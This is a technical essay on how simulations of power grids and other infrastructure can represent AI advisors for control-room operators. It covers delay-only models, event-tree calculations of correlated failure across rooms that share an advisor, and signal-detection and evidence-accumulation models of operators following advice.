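# Modelling AI decision support for operators in infrastructure simulations

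## How infrastructure simulations represent operators and their advisors

Engineers simulate power grids, process plants and other infrastructure to estimate how often a local fault grows into a large outage, and what would make that rarer. These simulations should include control-room operators, because their corrective actions stop faults from spreading. Many models represent operators only as a delay of some minutes between an alarm and a correction. Control rooms are now also starting to use software *advisors*, which propose a diagnosis or an action and leave the decision to the operator. An advisor may run on fixed rules, statistics or a language model. A modeller has to decide what it changes in the simulation.

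### Twenty minutes to relieve a line

In an example from the documentation of PowSyBl, a software library for modelling grids, a transmission line can carry 700 amperes indefinitely, up to 800 for 20 minutes, up to 900 for ten minutes, and more than that for one minute. If another line fails and the redirected power raises the current on this line to 780 amperes, the operator has a *time window* of 20 minutes in which a corrective action still prevents further damage.

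The window exists because metal heats slowly. Anghel, Werley and Motter, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, treat the line as a thin rod whose temperature climbs from a starting value T₀ towards an equilibrium Tₑ, which depends on the power flowing through it. The line sags and fails on reaching a critical temperature T*. Solving their heat equation for that moment gives

$$t = \frac{1}{\nu}\,\ln\frac{T_e - T_0}{T_e - T^*}$$

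where 1/ν is the time constant of the line's heating. With invented values of 50 °C at the start, 75 °C as the critical temperature, 85 °C as the equilibrium and a time constant of 16 minutes, the window comes to 20 minutes. If the flow is heavier from the outset and the equilibrium is 100 °C, only 11 minutes remain.

Protective relays, which disconnect power lines automatically, have to leave operators time to relieve an overload. *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings*, a document from the North American reliability body NERC, warns against relays that trip an overloaded line before operators can act. Some simulations simplify this to a counter. In the grid-control benchmark used in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), a line can stay overloaded for a set number of time steps, but it trips at once above a higher threshold.

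When the window closes, the line disconnects and its power moves onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. This can start a *cascade*, a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. Such cascades are among the main dangers of running a power system, according to *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018), a paper written partly at the French grid operator RTE.

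The operator's work in those 20 minutes falls into four stages. *Detection* means noticing the alarm and recognising that it matters. *Diagnosis* means finding out why the current rose. An outage elsewhere, a jump in wind generation and a faulty meter can look alike on the screen but call for different responses. The *diagnosis time* runs from the first sign of the fault to the operator's settled judgement of its cause. The third stage is the *choice of action*. The operator can redispatch, which means lowering the output of some generators and raising that of others, curtail a wind farm, or reconnect equipment inside a substation so that power takes a different route. Straub and colleagues point out that the same action can clear an overload on one line and worsen the flow on its neighbours. The last stage is *execution*, which takes time because equipment does not respond instantly. In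 their model, an order to curtail generation takes effect after 45 seconds, while an order to a battery takes effect after one second.

Real operators do not always go through these stages in order. If an action fails to reduce the current, they return to diagnosis with less time left.

### How a simulation turns this work into a delay

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Assessment of Multi-timescale Cascading Outages based on Markovian Tree Search*, are unusually explicit about what their delay represents. It is a single number covering the time the system takes to acquire data, analyse them and show the result, and the time operators take to judge and decide. The generators then begin to ramp towards their new output. The model therefore merges detection, diagnosis and choice, and represents only the physical part of execution separately. Khazeiynasab and Qi (2020), in *Resilience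 Analysis and Cascading Failure Modeling of Power Systems under Extreme Temperatures*, merge the ramping too and assume that a redispatch finishes within a minute.

How the number enters the model depends on the type of simulation. A *system dynamics* model consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows that fill or drain them. Unresolved overloads can form a stock U. New faults flow in at a rate f, and corrections flow out at a rate set by the average delay τ:

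$$\frac{dU}{dt} = f - \frac{U}{\tau}$$

This simple lag spreads individual response times exponentially around the average delay τ, so a share e^(−w/τ) of the overloads is still open when a window of length w closes. With a 20-minute window and an average delay of 15 minutes, the operator misses 26% of the windows. An advisor that reduces the average delay to 10 minutes lowers this to 14%. The advisor's estimated benefit depends on the assumed distribution of delays as well as on their average. If the modeller had made every overload wait exactly τ, the operator would have missed no windows in either case, and the advisor would have appeared to have no benefit.

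An *agent-based* model represents each operator as a separate entity with a set of rules. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) describes one in which a line's protection device sends an alarm to the operator agent when the flow reaches the line's rating. The agent waits for a set time, then an optimisation routine calculates the smallest change in generation that relieves the line, cutting customers' supply only as a last resort. The simulation then applies the result. If the line joins two control areas, the two operators first take two minutes to contact each other.

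On a heavily loaded test grid of 73 nodes, doubling the agent's wait from 15 to 30 minutes raised the expected unserved energy from grid break-ups by about 26%. Even an intervention five hours late cut that energy by about 30%, though this figure warrants caution because the model leaves out line heating.

The agent does not diagnose anything during its wait. Afterwards it receives an action computed from the true state of the simulated grid, so the operator in such a model may act late but is never mistaken. Anghel and colleagues do model mistakes, giving their operator a set probability of misjudging a line and letting it fail. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling of Electric Grids Operators* (Li and Le Blanc, 2020) reviews richer methods from psychology and reliability engineering.

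### What the advisor takes over

Advisors differ in how many of the four stages they help with. Some only diagnose. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems for infrastructure, describes one called DrAgent, which sets out its analysis of a fault step by step so that the operator can inspect it. Others also recommend an action. GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) presents as one of the first AI tools to reach a grid control room, offers several plans for dealing with an overload and leaves full control with the operator. A third kind also prepares the orders and sends them once the operator confirms, so the operator still decides but may only have to click to approve.

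The table shows these differences for the overloaded line. The minutes are invented and only illustrate where each kind of advisor saves time.

| Stage | No advisor | Advisor diagnoses | Advisor also recommends | System executes on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choice of action | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Execution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total, in minutes | 17 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

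Automatic execution saves little time here because the generators ramp no faster than before. It may also make operators less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis. An operator who has to work out the redispatch has more chance to notice that the flows do not fit the diagnosis than one who only confirms a finished plan.

Language-model assistants can fill any of these roles. Unlike a conventional tool, which answers the questions its designers foresaw, a language model lets the operator type "what happens if I also lose the northern line?" and get a reply in sentences, with reasons. Two of the systems in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, GridMind and X-GridAgent, pass such requests to conventional power-flow solvers, which do the calculation. This removes one source of error, but the model may still misread the question, give the solver outdated grid data, or misreport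 a correct result. Its prose will probably read just as smoothly when it makes these mistakes, whereas a rule-based tool that meets an unfamiliar fault is more likely to return an error or nothing at all. An explanation helps operators who have time to check it against the measurements, but a wrong one may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing to those who don't.

### The delay-only model and what it leaves out

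The easiest way to add any of these advisors to an existing simulation is to shorten the operator's delay, for example by changing the 17 in the table to a 12 or a 9. A *delay-only model* represents the advisor only in this way.

Representing the advisor as a change in the operator's delay is practical because many simulations already contain that parameter and need not be rebuilt. It is also a single parameter that experimenters can measure, by timing operators in a training simulator with and without the advisor. Measurement would improve on current practice, because modellers have mostly assumed their delays, and their assumptions differ widely. Khazeiynasab and Qi and Yao and colleagues both ran versions of the 73-node grid that Schläpfer and colleagues used, but Khazeiynasab and Qi allowed one minute for a redispatch, while Yao and colleagues put 30 minutes before it. *Failure Probability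 Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) leaves the operator out for the first hour, citing the typical time scale of operator actions.

Grid companies can also use the result. Yao and colleagues varied the delay on a four-node grid and plotted the expected loss of supply against it. The expected loss rose with the delay, most steeply when the delay was short. They offer the curve as an aid for weighing the cost of a control-system upgrade against its effect. An advisor is one such upgrade, and the curve may be all a company needs to assess it if its advice is almost always right or operators reliably catch its errors.

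Suppose instead that the advisor in the table's second column names the wrong cause. The operator accepts this diagnosis in minute 5, completes a redispatch in minute 12 and sees that the current has not fallen. Eight minutes remain, but a new diagnosis without the advisor takes nine, so the line trips. An operator working alone would have relieved the line in minute 17. A delay-only model records the same episode as a success with eight minutes to spare.

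Acting on wrong advice is a *commission error*, while failing to act because the advisor or alarm gave no warning is an *omission error*. A simulated run by Khazeiynasab and Qi shows why responding faster does not prevent omission errors. Their operator knows only the fixed rating of each line, but hot weather lowers the load that the line can actually bear. One line was carrying 498.5 megavolt-amperes, which was below its fixed rating of 500 but above its true limit of 492.4, so the operator saw nothing wrong. After 13 minutes the line tripped and set off a cascade that took out 19 lines in all. Cutting the operator's delay to zero would not have saved the first line, because the operator had not begun to respond.

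*Overreliance* means accepting an advisor's output without the checking that its reliability calls for. It is a way of working, while the two errors are events, and either can occur without the other. An operator who checks conscientiously can still act on wrong advice, and one who checks nothing for months can come to no harm because the advisor happened to be right. An advisor that is wrong in one of ten diagnoses calls for more checking than one that is wrong in one of a thousand. A shorter delay is not enough to establish overreliance, because the operator may have saved the time either by finding the fault sooner or by no longer checking.

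If the overloaded line instead joins two control areas, both control rooms may use a *shared advisor*, meaning one advisor or copies of one model. In the simulation by Schläpfer and colleagues, the call between the two operators only adds a two-minute delay. A real call also gives one operator the chance to doubt the other's diagnosis. But if both have just read the same wrong diagnosis from the same software, the call is more likely to confirm it than to expose it. The two rooms then fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, which is called *correlated failure*. A delay-only model shows both control rooms becoming faster, but its single parameter, however well measured, may hide these failures.

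## Calculating how often advisor and operator fail together

A short probability calculation can estimate how many failures a delay-only model misses. It uses an *event tree*, a diagram in which reliability engineers split an event into branches and give each branch a probability. With an advisor in the control room, there are four branches, because the advice can be right or wrong and the operator can follow it or not. *PSA Integration*, an undated wiki page on safety assessment, adds the same four branches to a conventional event tree.

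### The four branches

Let e be the advisor's error rate, the share of events in which its advice is wrong, and let f be the follow rate. Operators follow wrong advice in a share ef of events. The model assumes that they always fail in these events, because they try to correct a fault that does not exist while the real one goes uncorrected.

In a further share e(1 − f) of cases, the operator rejects the wrong advice and has to find the cause alone. Let u be the chance that an unaided operator misses the time window, and assume for now that it is the same for an operator who has rejected wrong advice.

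The advice is right in the remaining share, 1 − e. Most operators follow it and a few reject it, but a single number a can cover both groups: the chance of missing the window when the advice is correct. Timing experiments with correct advice measure this mixture anyway. Adding up the branches gives

$$P(\text{fail}) = e\,[\,f + (1-f)\,u\,] + (1-e)\,a$$

*PSA Integration* counts two of the branches as successes: following right advice and overriding wrong advice. An operator in either branch can still act too late when time is limited, so the formula includes u and a.

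"Wrong advice" includes silence when there should have been an alarm. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an operator who fails to react because no alarm came. For such omission errors, f is the probability that the operator takes the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

The formula has a precedent in medicine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They wrote the reader's failure probability as the sum of two terms, one for cases where the software is right and one for cases where it is wrong. The formula above splits the second term by whether the reader follows the software.

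### One control room

Suppose an operator has 20 minutes to diagnose a fault. The median diagnosis takes 12 minutes without an advisor and six with correct advice. The advisor is wrong in 5% of events, and operators follow 60% of its wrong advice. These numbers are invented. The way to measure the follow rate is to deliberately give people wrong advice in experiments.

For the spread of times around these medians, human reliability analysts often use the lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Kohlhepp (2005), in a thesis on how analysts of nuclear plants apply their judgement, gives the usual formula for the chance of exceeding a window w when the median time is m:

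$$P(\text{late}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(w/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how much crews differ in responding to the same signals. Harder diagnoses and weaker procedures raise σ. Kohlhepp first subtracts the time the action takes, which the example ignores. With σ set at 0.6, another assumption, unaided operators miss the window in 19.7% of events, and operators with correct advice miss it in 2.2%.

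A delay-only model stops there and reports a fall from 19.7% to 2.2%. The four branches give a different total.

| Branch | Events per 1,000 | Chance of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, followed | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 20 | 19.7% | 4 |
| Right advice | 950 | 2.2% | 21 |
| All events | 1,000 | 5.5% | 55 |

The advisor still prevents most failures, but the delay-only model understates the number that remain by a factor of 2.5. Over half of the remaining failures come from the 30 events in which the operator followed wrong advice.

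Strigini and colleagues point out that, in such a formula, even a perfect advisor leaves a minimum failure rate, here 2.2%, which only better operators or more time can lower. They also note that failures rise linearly above this minimum as the advisor's error rate increases, as long as operators do not change their behaviour. In this example, each extra percentage point of advisor error adds about 0.66 points of failure, so operators fail more often with the advisor than without it once its error rate exceeds about 27%. They add that behaviour may well change, since people who see a machine improve may pay less attention.

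The assumed timings are at least plausible. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) reports response times from licensed nuclear crews. After an uncomplicated rupture of a steam-generator tube, 14 crews took just over ten minutes on average to enter the correct procedure, which formally completes the diagnosis, and the slowest took 16. Across 36 runs, more than half of them with complications, the average was about 15 minutes, close to the 14-minute mean of the lognormal distribution assumed here for unaided operators. However, nuclear crews work through written emergency procedures, so grid operators' times may differ.

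The shape of the distribution is less certain. Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) found in *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* that times for some operator tasks fit a lognormal distribution, while others fit different curves. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) checked a related model against simulator timings and found agreement with its basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to how the analyst classified the operators' behaviour.

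The comparison depends a good deal on the spread. If σ were 0.4, slow responses would be rarer, and unaided operators would miss the window in 10.1% of events. With the advisor, the delay-only model would predict failures in only 0.13% of events, while the full model would predict 3.3%, or 25 times as many. A delay-only model is most misleading when it predicts the fewest failures with the advisor, because operators with correct advice are then almost never late and wrong advice causes nearly all the failures.

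### Three control rooms

Now let three control rooms face the same event, each with its own part of the correction to make, and give them a shared advisor. When the advice is right, all three operators have right advice. When it is wrong, all three have the same wrong advice. Assume that beyond this the operators work separately. The chance that all three fail is then

$$P(\text{all fail}) = e\,[\,f + (1-f)\,u\,]^3 + (1-e)\,a^3$$

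The calculation has to cube the failure probability within each branch before combining the branches. Cubing the one-room result of 5.5% would treat the advisor's errors as independent from room to room. A simulation has the same flaw if it draws a new random number for the advice in every room instead of one for the whole event.

In the example, all three rooms fail in 1.57% of events. Three unaided rooms would all fail in 0.77% of events if their failures were independent. Cubing the failure rate for one room gives only 0.017%, about a ninetieth of the correct figure. Almost all of these triple failures occur in the 5% of events with wrong advice, because three operators with correct advice are very rarely all late in the same event.

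The same advisor thus makes each room safer but makes all three more likely to fail at once. Its break-even error rate falls from 27% for one room to 8% for two and 2.5% for three. An advisor that is wrong in 5% of events is therefore well below the break-even rate for one room but above the rate for three.

Which test matters depends on how much damage simultaneous failures cause. The advisor reduces the average number of failing rooms per event from 0.59 to 0.17. If a triple failure did only three times as much damage as a single one, the company should clearly install the advisor. For the advisor to do more harm than good, a failure of all three rooms would have to cause additional damage equal to that of about 53 single-room failures. That is conceivable in a power grid, where separate faults may stay local while simultaneous ones start a cascade, but this cannot be determined from the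 event tree.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Modest changes could close the gap between 0.77% and 1.57%. The second to fourth rows of the table each change one assumption in the base case. The last three rows assume that unaided operators reach a wrong diagnosis in 10% of events, and each builds on the row before it.

| Assumption | One room, unaided | One room, aided | Three rooms, unaided | Three rooms, shared advisor |
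|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 19.7% | 5.5% | 0.77% | 1.57% |
| Operators lose six minutes before rejecting wrong advice | 19.7% | 5.9% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| A quarter of those who follow wrong advice recover in time | 19.7% | 4.8% | 0.77% | 0.74% |
| All rooms follow wrong advice together or reject it together | 19.7% | 5.5% | 0.77% | 3.0% |
| Unaided operators misdiagnose 10% of events, each room separately | 27.8% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
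| The same 10% of events mislead every room | 27.8% | 5.7% | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| The advisor's errors all fall within that 10% | 27.8% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 5.0% |

Strigini and colleagues warned that they saw no evidence that people given wrong advice perform the same as they would with no advice, so the calculation assumes that an operator loses six minutes following a false lead. This leaves 14 of the original 20 minutes and doubles the chance of missing the window from 20% to 40%.

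Recovery has the opposite effect. If a quarter of the operators who follow wrong advice notice the mistake and start again in time, the shared advisor is no worse than none. A lower follow rate also helps, and below about 42%, three rooms are better off with the advisor. The follow rate therefore needs careful measurement, although a single room would be better off with the advisor even if operators followed all the wrong advice.

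The base case also gives unaided operators an unfair advantage, because it assumes they can respond too late but never make a mistake. Some will identify the wrong cause even without software advice. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calculates separate probabilities for running out of time and for errors of thinking in its human reliability analysis method.

Suppose that unaided operators misdiagnose 10% of events and always fail when they do, and that correct advice prevents every misdiagnosis. Operators who reject wrong advice misdiagnose as often as unaided operators. If the rooms make these mistakes independently, all three now fail in 2.1% of events unaided and in 1.8% with the shared advisor. Joint failure is now more common without the advisor than with it, a reversal that occurs once unaided operators misdiagnose more than about 8% of events.

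Assuming independence still understates how often unaided rooms fail together. Their operators may have had the same training, use similar procedures and see data from the same meters, so whatever misleads one may mislead the others. Hamza (2024), in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, notes that assuming that human failures are independent can give unrealistically small probabilities, and that even the first US reactor safety study did not do so. Reliability analysts have formulas for partial dependence. In the extreme case, where the same 10% of events mislead every room, unaided rooms fail together in 10.7% of events, which is more than five times the rate with the shared advisor.

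### When a delay-only model understates the benefit

For a single room, these figures support the defence that the delay-only model is too harsh on the advisor, since it gives no credit for the misdiagnoses that correct advice prevents. With the 10% of misdiagnoses added, the delay-only model predicts a failure rate of 12.0%, because the advisor prevents none of them. The full model predicts 5.7%, even though it counts the wrong advice, and would still predict only 10.3% if correct advice prevented just half the misdiagnoses.

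For three rooms, the same delay-only model errs in the opposite direction. It treats misdiagnoses as independent and predicts that all three rooms fail in 0.17% of events, about a tenth of the full model's 1.8%. Preventing misdiagnoses mainly affects failures within each room, while shared wrong advice mainly affects failures across rooms. The two effects therefore do not cancel out, and no single adjustment to the delay can correct both figures.

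### Four routes to joint failure

When an operator and an advisor, or several operators, fail together, the cause can vary. Incident records may look the same whatever the cause, but different causes need different remedies.

**The operator follows the advice.** Only the advisor makes the original mistake, and the operator adopts it. Strigini and colleagues compared two ways of reading X-rays with software. The reader can examine the films alone and then review that judgement using the software's marks, or can look at both from the start. Working alone first protects the reader's own judgement but takes longer. They doubted that readers would always work alone first, so they chose a model that allows the software to influence the reader in any way. Operators with 20 minutes may be even less willing to spend part of that time on their own diagnosis.

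A single follow rate also does not show what the operator believed before seeing the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sorts decisions by the human's initial judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. This separates an operator who abandons a correct diagnosis to follow wrong advice from one who was already wrong and received advice that agreed. The advisor caused the failure only in the first case. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by recording the operator's diagnosis before showing the advice.

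**Bad telemetry can mislead both advisor and operator.** They usually read the same meters, so a faulty one can lead both to the same wrong cause even if neither influences the other. Missing data can do similar harm. In a harder version of the tube rupture that Massaiu describes, a steam-line break and failed sensors left the crews without the radiation readings that normally point to the ruptured tube. An advisor connected to the same sensors would have lacked those readings too. Fourteen crews took nearly 21 minutes on average to enter the correct procedure, twice as long as in the plain version, and the slowest took 40 minutes.

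Agreement between operator and advisor is weak evidence when both rely on the same meter. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this with an *overlap coefficient*, the share of the AI's cues that the human already holds. If the overlap is complete, the AI's opinion adds no evidence, and a perfectly rational operator would give it no extra weight. An operator who overlooks the overlap counts the same meter twice. When people depart from the rational benchmark, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. The remedy is a measurement from a separate source, since removing the advisor would not repair the meter. If telemetry or anything else confines the advisor's errors to events that also mislead the operators, as in the last row of the table, the operators cannot catch those errors, and all three rooms fail in 5.0% of events.

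A rare combination of faults may be hard for both the operator and the software, so both may fail even when every meter works and neither sees the other's answer. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, traces joint failures of redundant components to this kind of variation. If the components' failure probabilities rise and fall together as conditions change, they fail together more often than their average failure probabilities suggest.

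Some work on human-AI teams still assumes that human and AI errors are only weakly related. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) counts a failure only when human and AI both miss the same hazard, and gives the example of a researcher who catches 80% of hazards and an assistant that catches 70%. If their misses are independent, both overlook 6% of hazards. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on how many of the researcher's misses the assistant catches. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) also assumes independence, but argues that it is plausible on easy cases because human mistakes there are sparse and resemble random noise. That argument may not apply to events that threaten a grid, which are unlikely to be easy cases.

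Strigini and colleagues show the effect with invented but realistic figures for X-rays that contain a cancer. The software misses 7% of the easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and a miss raises the reader's failure rate from 14% to 18%. It misses 41% of the difficult 10%, where a miss raises the reader's failure rate from 40% to 90%. Multiplying the software's average miss rate by the average increase in the reader's failure rate suggests that misses add 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate. They actually add 2.3, because the software misses difficult cases more often and those misses also affect the reader more.

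Making the software ten times more reliable on easy X-rays lowers the result only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. A buyer of a control-room advisor should therefore ask for its error rate by type of event. Strigini and colleagues also warn that people may fail more often when the software fails simply because both struggle with the same cases. The data can then look as if people followed the software, even if they paid no attention to it.

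**Several rooms share an advisor.** The danger is that every room receives the wrong advice during the same event, even if the advisor is wrong no more often and each operator performs no worse than in a single room. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes how a flawed AI can produce correlated errors across operators and leave them confident in the wrong answer. Majority votes and confidence ratings, which normally help a team find its mistakes, then favour the wrong answer.

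Giving each room a different advisor would help to the extent that the products err on different events. With the base-case numbers, the rate at which all three rooms fail would be between 0.017%, if the errors are unrelated, and 1.57%, if they are identical. The rate may still be closer to 1.57% for products from different companies if their models were trained on similar data, so a buyer needs to know how much the products' errors overlap.

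## Decision models that link speed to accuracy

The event tree used the response time, the advisor's error rate and the follow rate as separate inputs. A real operator's speed and accuracy come from the same process. Someone diagnosing a fault gathers evidence until one explanation seems good enough, and stopping earlier saves time but makes an error more likely. If advice works by changing how much evidence the operator gathers, a modeller cannot shorten the diagnosis time without also changing the probability of error.

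Psychologists have two related models of how people make decisions. Signal detection theory describes only how accurately people judge noisy evidence, while evidence accumulation models also describe how long they take.

### How accurate operator and advisor can be together

Suppose an operator has to decide whether a high current reading comes from a real overload or a faulty meter. Signal detection theory sums up what the operator has seen in one number, the strength of the evidence for an overload. Noise makes this number vary from event to event, but on average it is higher when the overload is real. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of the noise. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual formula:

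$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of real overloads that the operator recognises, F is the share of faulty readings that the operator mistakes for overloads, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An operator with H at 84% and F at 16% has a d' of 2, while an operator who is purely guessing has a d' of zero.

Now let an advisor judge the same event. If the operator could see how strong the advisor's evidence was and weigh it perfectly, the sensitivity of the two together would be

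$$d'^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2}$$

where d₁ and d₂ are their separate sensitivities and r is the correlation between the noise in their judgements. If each has a d' of 2, the team reaches 2.83 when r is zero, 2.31 when it is 0.5 and 2.11 when it is 0.8. With overloads and faulty readings equally common, one judge alone errs in 16% of events, and the team errs in 8%, 12% and 15% respectively.

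A weaker partner adds nothing once r, the correlation between the partners' noise, reaches the ratio of the lower sensitivity to the higher. If the advisor's sensitivity is 3 and the operator's is 2, the team reaches 3.61 when their noise is unrelated, but only 3.06 at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.67 it reaches 3, the same as the advisor alone. Whether an operator is a useful check on a good advisor therefore depends heavily on r.

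*Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (Steyvers et al., 2022) estimates such a correlation from data. Its model combines the answers and confidence ratings of people and neural networks that classified the same distorted photographs. Steyvers and colleagues found that a human-machine combination can outperform people alone or machines alone even if one is less accurate than the other, provided the difference in accuracy stays within a limit that depends on the correlation.

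In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found indirect signs that cases which mislead an AI also mislead many people. Their ten datasets covered subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and deepfake videos. They took cases in which an AI and an unaided person disagreed, and let a second unaided person's answer break the tie. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time.

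### How much wrong advice a rational operator follows

Most advisors give a cause but not the strength of the evidence for it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection to people who work with such automatic alerts, with power-plant control rooms as one example. In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published the same year, the machine gives its output first, and the operator then needs less evidence to agree with it and more to disagree.

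The size of this adjustment should depend on how often the advisor is right. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives a formula for the best cut-off. For an operator with a d' of 2 and an advisor that is right 95% of the time, with unrelated noise, the operator should reject the advice only if the contrary evidence lies at least 1.47 standard deviations beyond the neutral point. With this cut-off, the operator rejects fewer than 1% of correct recommendations but follows 68% of wrong ones. The operator then errs in 4.0% of events, compared with 5% for the advisor alone and 16% for the operator alone.

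A high follow rate is not enough to establish overreliance, because using a good advisor well may require one, at least in a single control room. But operators who each minimise their own errors could follow the advisor more than about 42% of the time, the rate above which the event tree's three rooms were better off without a shared advisor.

### How far people fall short

In experiments, people usually do worse than the optimum. Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people to judge whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid, which participants knew to be right 93% of the time, gave its answer before each image. With its help, their accuracy rose from about 84% to 90%. They would have scored higher by copying the aid every time, and the optimum under the formula above is about 96%. Their d' was about one unit below the optimum in all three experiments. In two of them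 the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, but the ratings did not measurably help participants.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found the shortfall. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. Participants' main error was using the aid too little.

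People can reject too much correct AI advice and still follow some incorrect advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. Some caution was reasonable, because the AI was right in only about 62% of these disagreements, compared with 77% of all cases. An AI's average accuracy can therefore overstate how far operators should trust it when it disagrees with them.

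### Adding time

Evidence accumulation models represent a decision as a running total of evidence. In the *diffusion* version, which *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) uses for choices between cooperating and defecting, the total starts between two bounds, one for each answer. It drifts towards the correct bound while noise pushes it back and forth, and the person answers when it reaches either one. Let the drift be v, the noise 1 and the bounds +a for the correct answer and −a for the wrong one. From a starting point x, the probability P of a correct answer and the mean time T are

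$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2v(a+x)}}{1-e^{-4va}}, \qquad T = \frac{a(2P-1)-x}{v}$$

The second formula is the average distance travelled divided by the drift. With a drift of 1, bounds at ±1 and a start in the middle, the operator is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Moving the bounds out to ±1.5 raises accuracy to 95% but lengthens the average decision to 1.36 units.

A model can represent advice by moving the starting point towards the advised answer, here by 0.5. The operator then needs less evidence to reach the correct answer if the advice is right, and more if it is wrong.

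| | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% | 0.76 |
| Right advice | 97% | 0.44 |
| Wrong advice | 64% | 0.79 |

If the advice is right 95% of the time, the mean time falls by 40% and the error rate falls from 12% to 4.8%. Over a third of the remaining errors occur when the advice is wrong, although it is wrong in only 5% of events.

The model now calculates the follow rate instead of taking it as a separate input. The result is 36%, which includes operators who would have made the same mistake on their own. A larger shift saves more time but raises the follow rate. With a shift of 0.8, the mean time falls by 74% and errors fall to 4.2%, but the follow rate rises to 66%. The higher follow rate matters mainly where several rooms share an advisor.

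The times also depend on whether the operator accepts the advice. With the shift of 0.5, operators who accept the advice take 0.42 units on average and those who reject it take 0.99, whether or not the advice is right. Misled operators therefore finish as quickly as those the advisor has helped, and an analyst cannot tell them apart from response times alone. Operators who correctly reject wrong advice take 30% longer than unaided operators and are more likely to miss the time window. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which longer decisions went with rejecting more wrong advice but also more right advice.

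### The same time saving with different error rates

A higher drift or closer bounds can also lower the mean time, without a shift in the starting point. The advisor may raise the drift by supplying better evidence, for example by displaying a measurement that the operator would otherwise have had to look for. Less checking brings the bounds closer together. In the table, each of these changes is adjusted until it saves the same 40%.

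| What changes | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no advisor) | 0.76 | 12% |
| Better evidence: drift rises to 2.15 | 0.45 | 1.4% |
| Shifted start: 0.5 towards advice that is right 95% of the time | 0.45 | 4.8% |
| Less checking: bounds move in to ±0.73 | 0.45 | 19% |

A model that includes only delay treats all three advisors alike, even though one removes most of the operator's errors and another adds to them. Timing experiments therefore also need to record whether the answers were correct.

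### What models fitted to real decisions found

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted an accumulation model to data from a simulated air traffic control task. Twenty-four people, mostly students, each judged 2,400 times whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. In half the trials, an aid that was right 90% of the time recommended an answer. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94% but did not make correct answers faster (2.08 seconds, compared with 2.03 unaided). Incorrect advice lowered accuracy to 73% and slowed correct answers to 2.48 seconds.

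This aid reduced the overall error rate from 11% to about 8%, but a delay-only model would have shown no benefit. A third of the remaining errors came from the 10% of trials in which the aid gave wrong advice. That share of errors is close to the one in the invented example.

The starting-point account predicts that correct advice saves time, so it does not fit these results. Strickland and colleagues instead used a *race model*, in which evidence for each answer accumulates separately and the first answer to reach its threshold is chosen. Advice mainly slowed the accumulation of evidence for the opposite answer. This prevented errors without speeding up the advised answer, which still needed evidence from the aircraft. They also tested a version in which advice gave one answer an initial boost, as in the starting-point account, and found no support for it.

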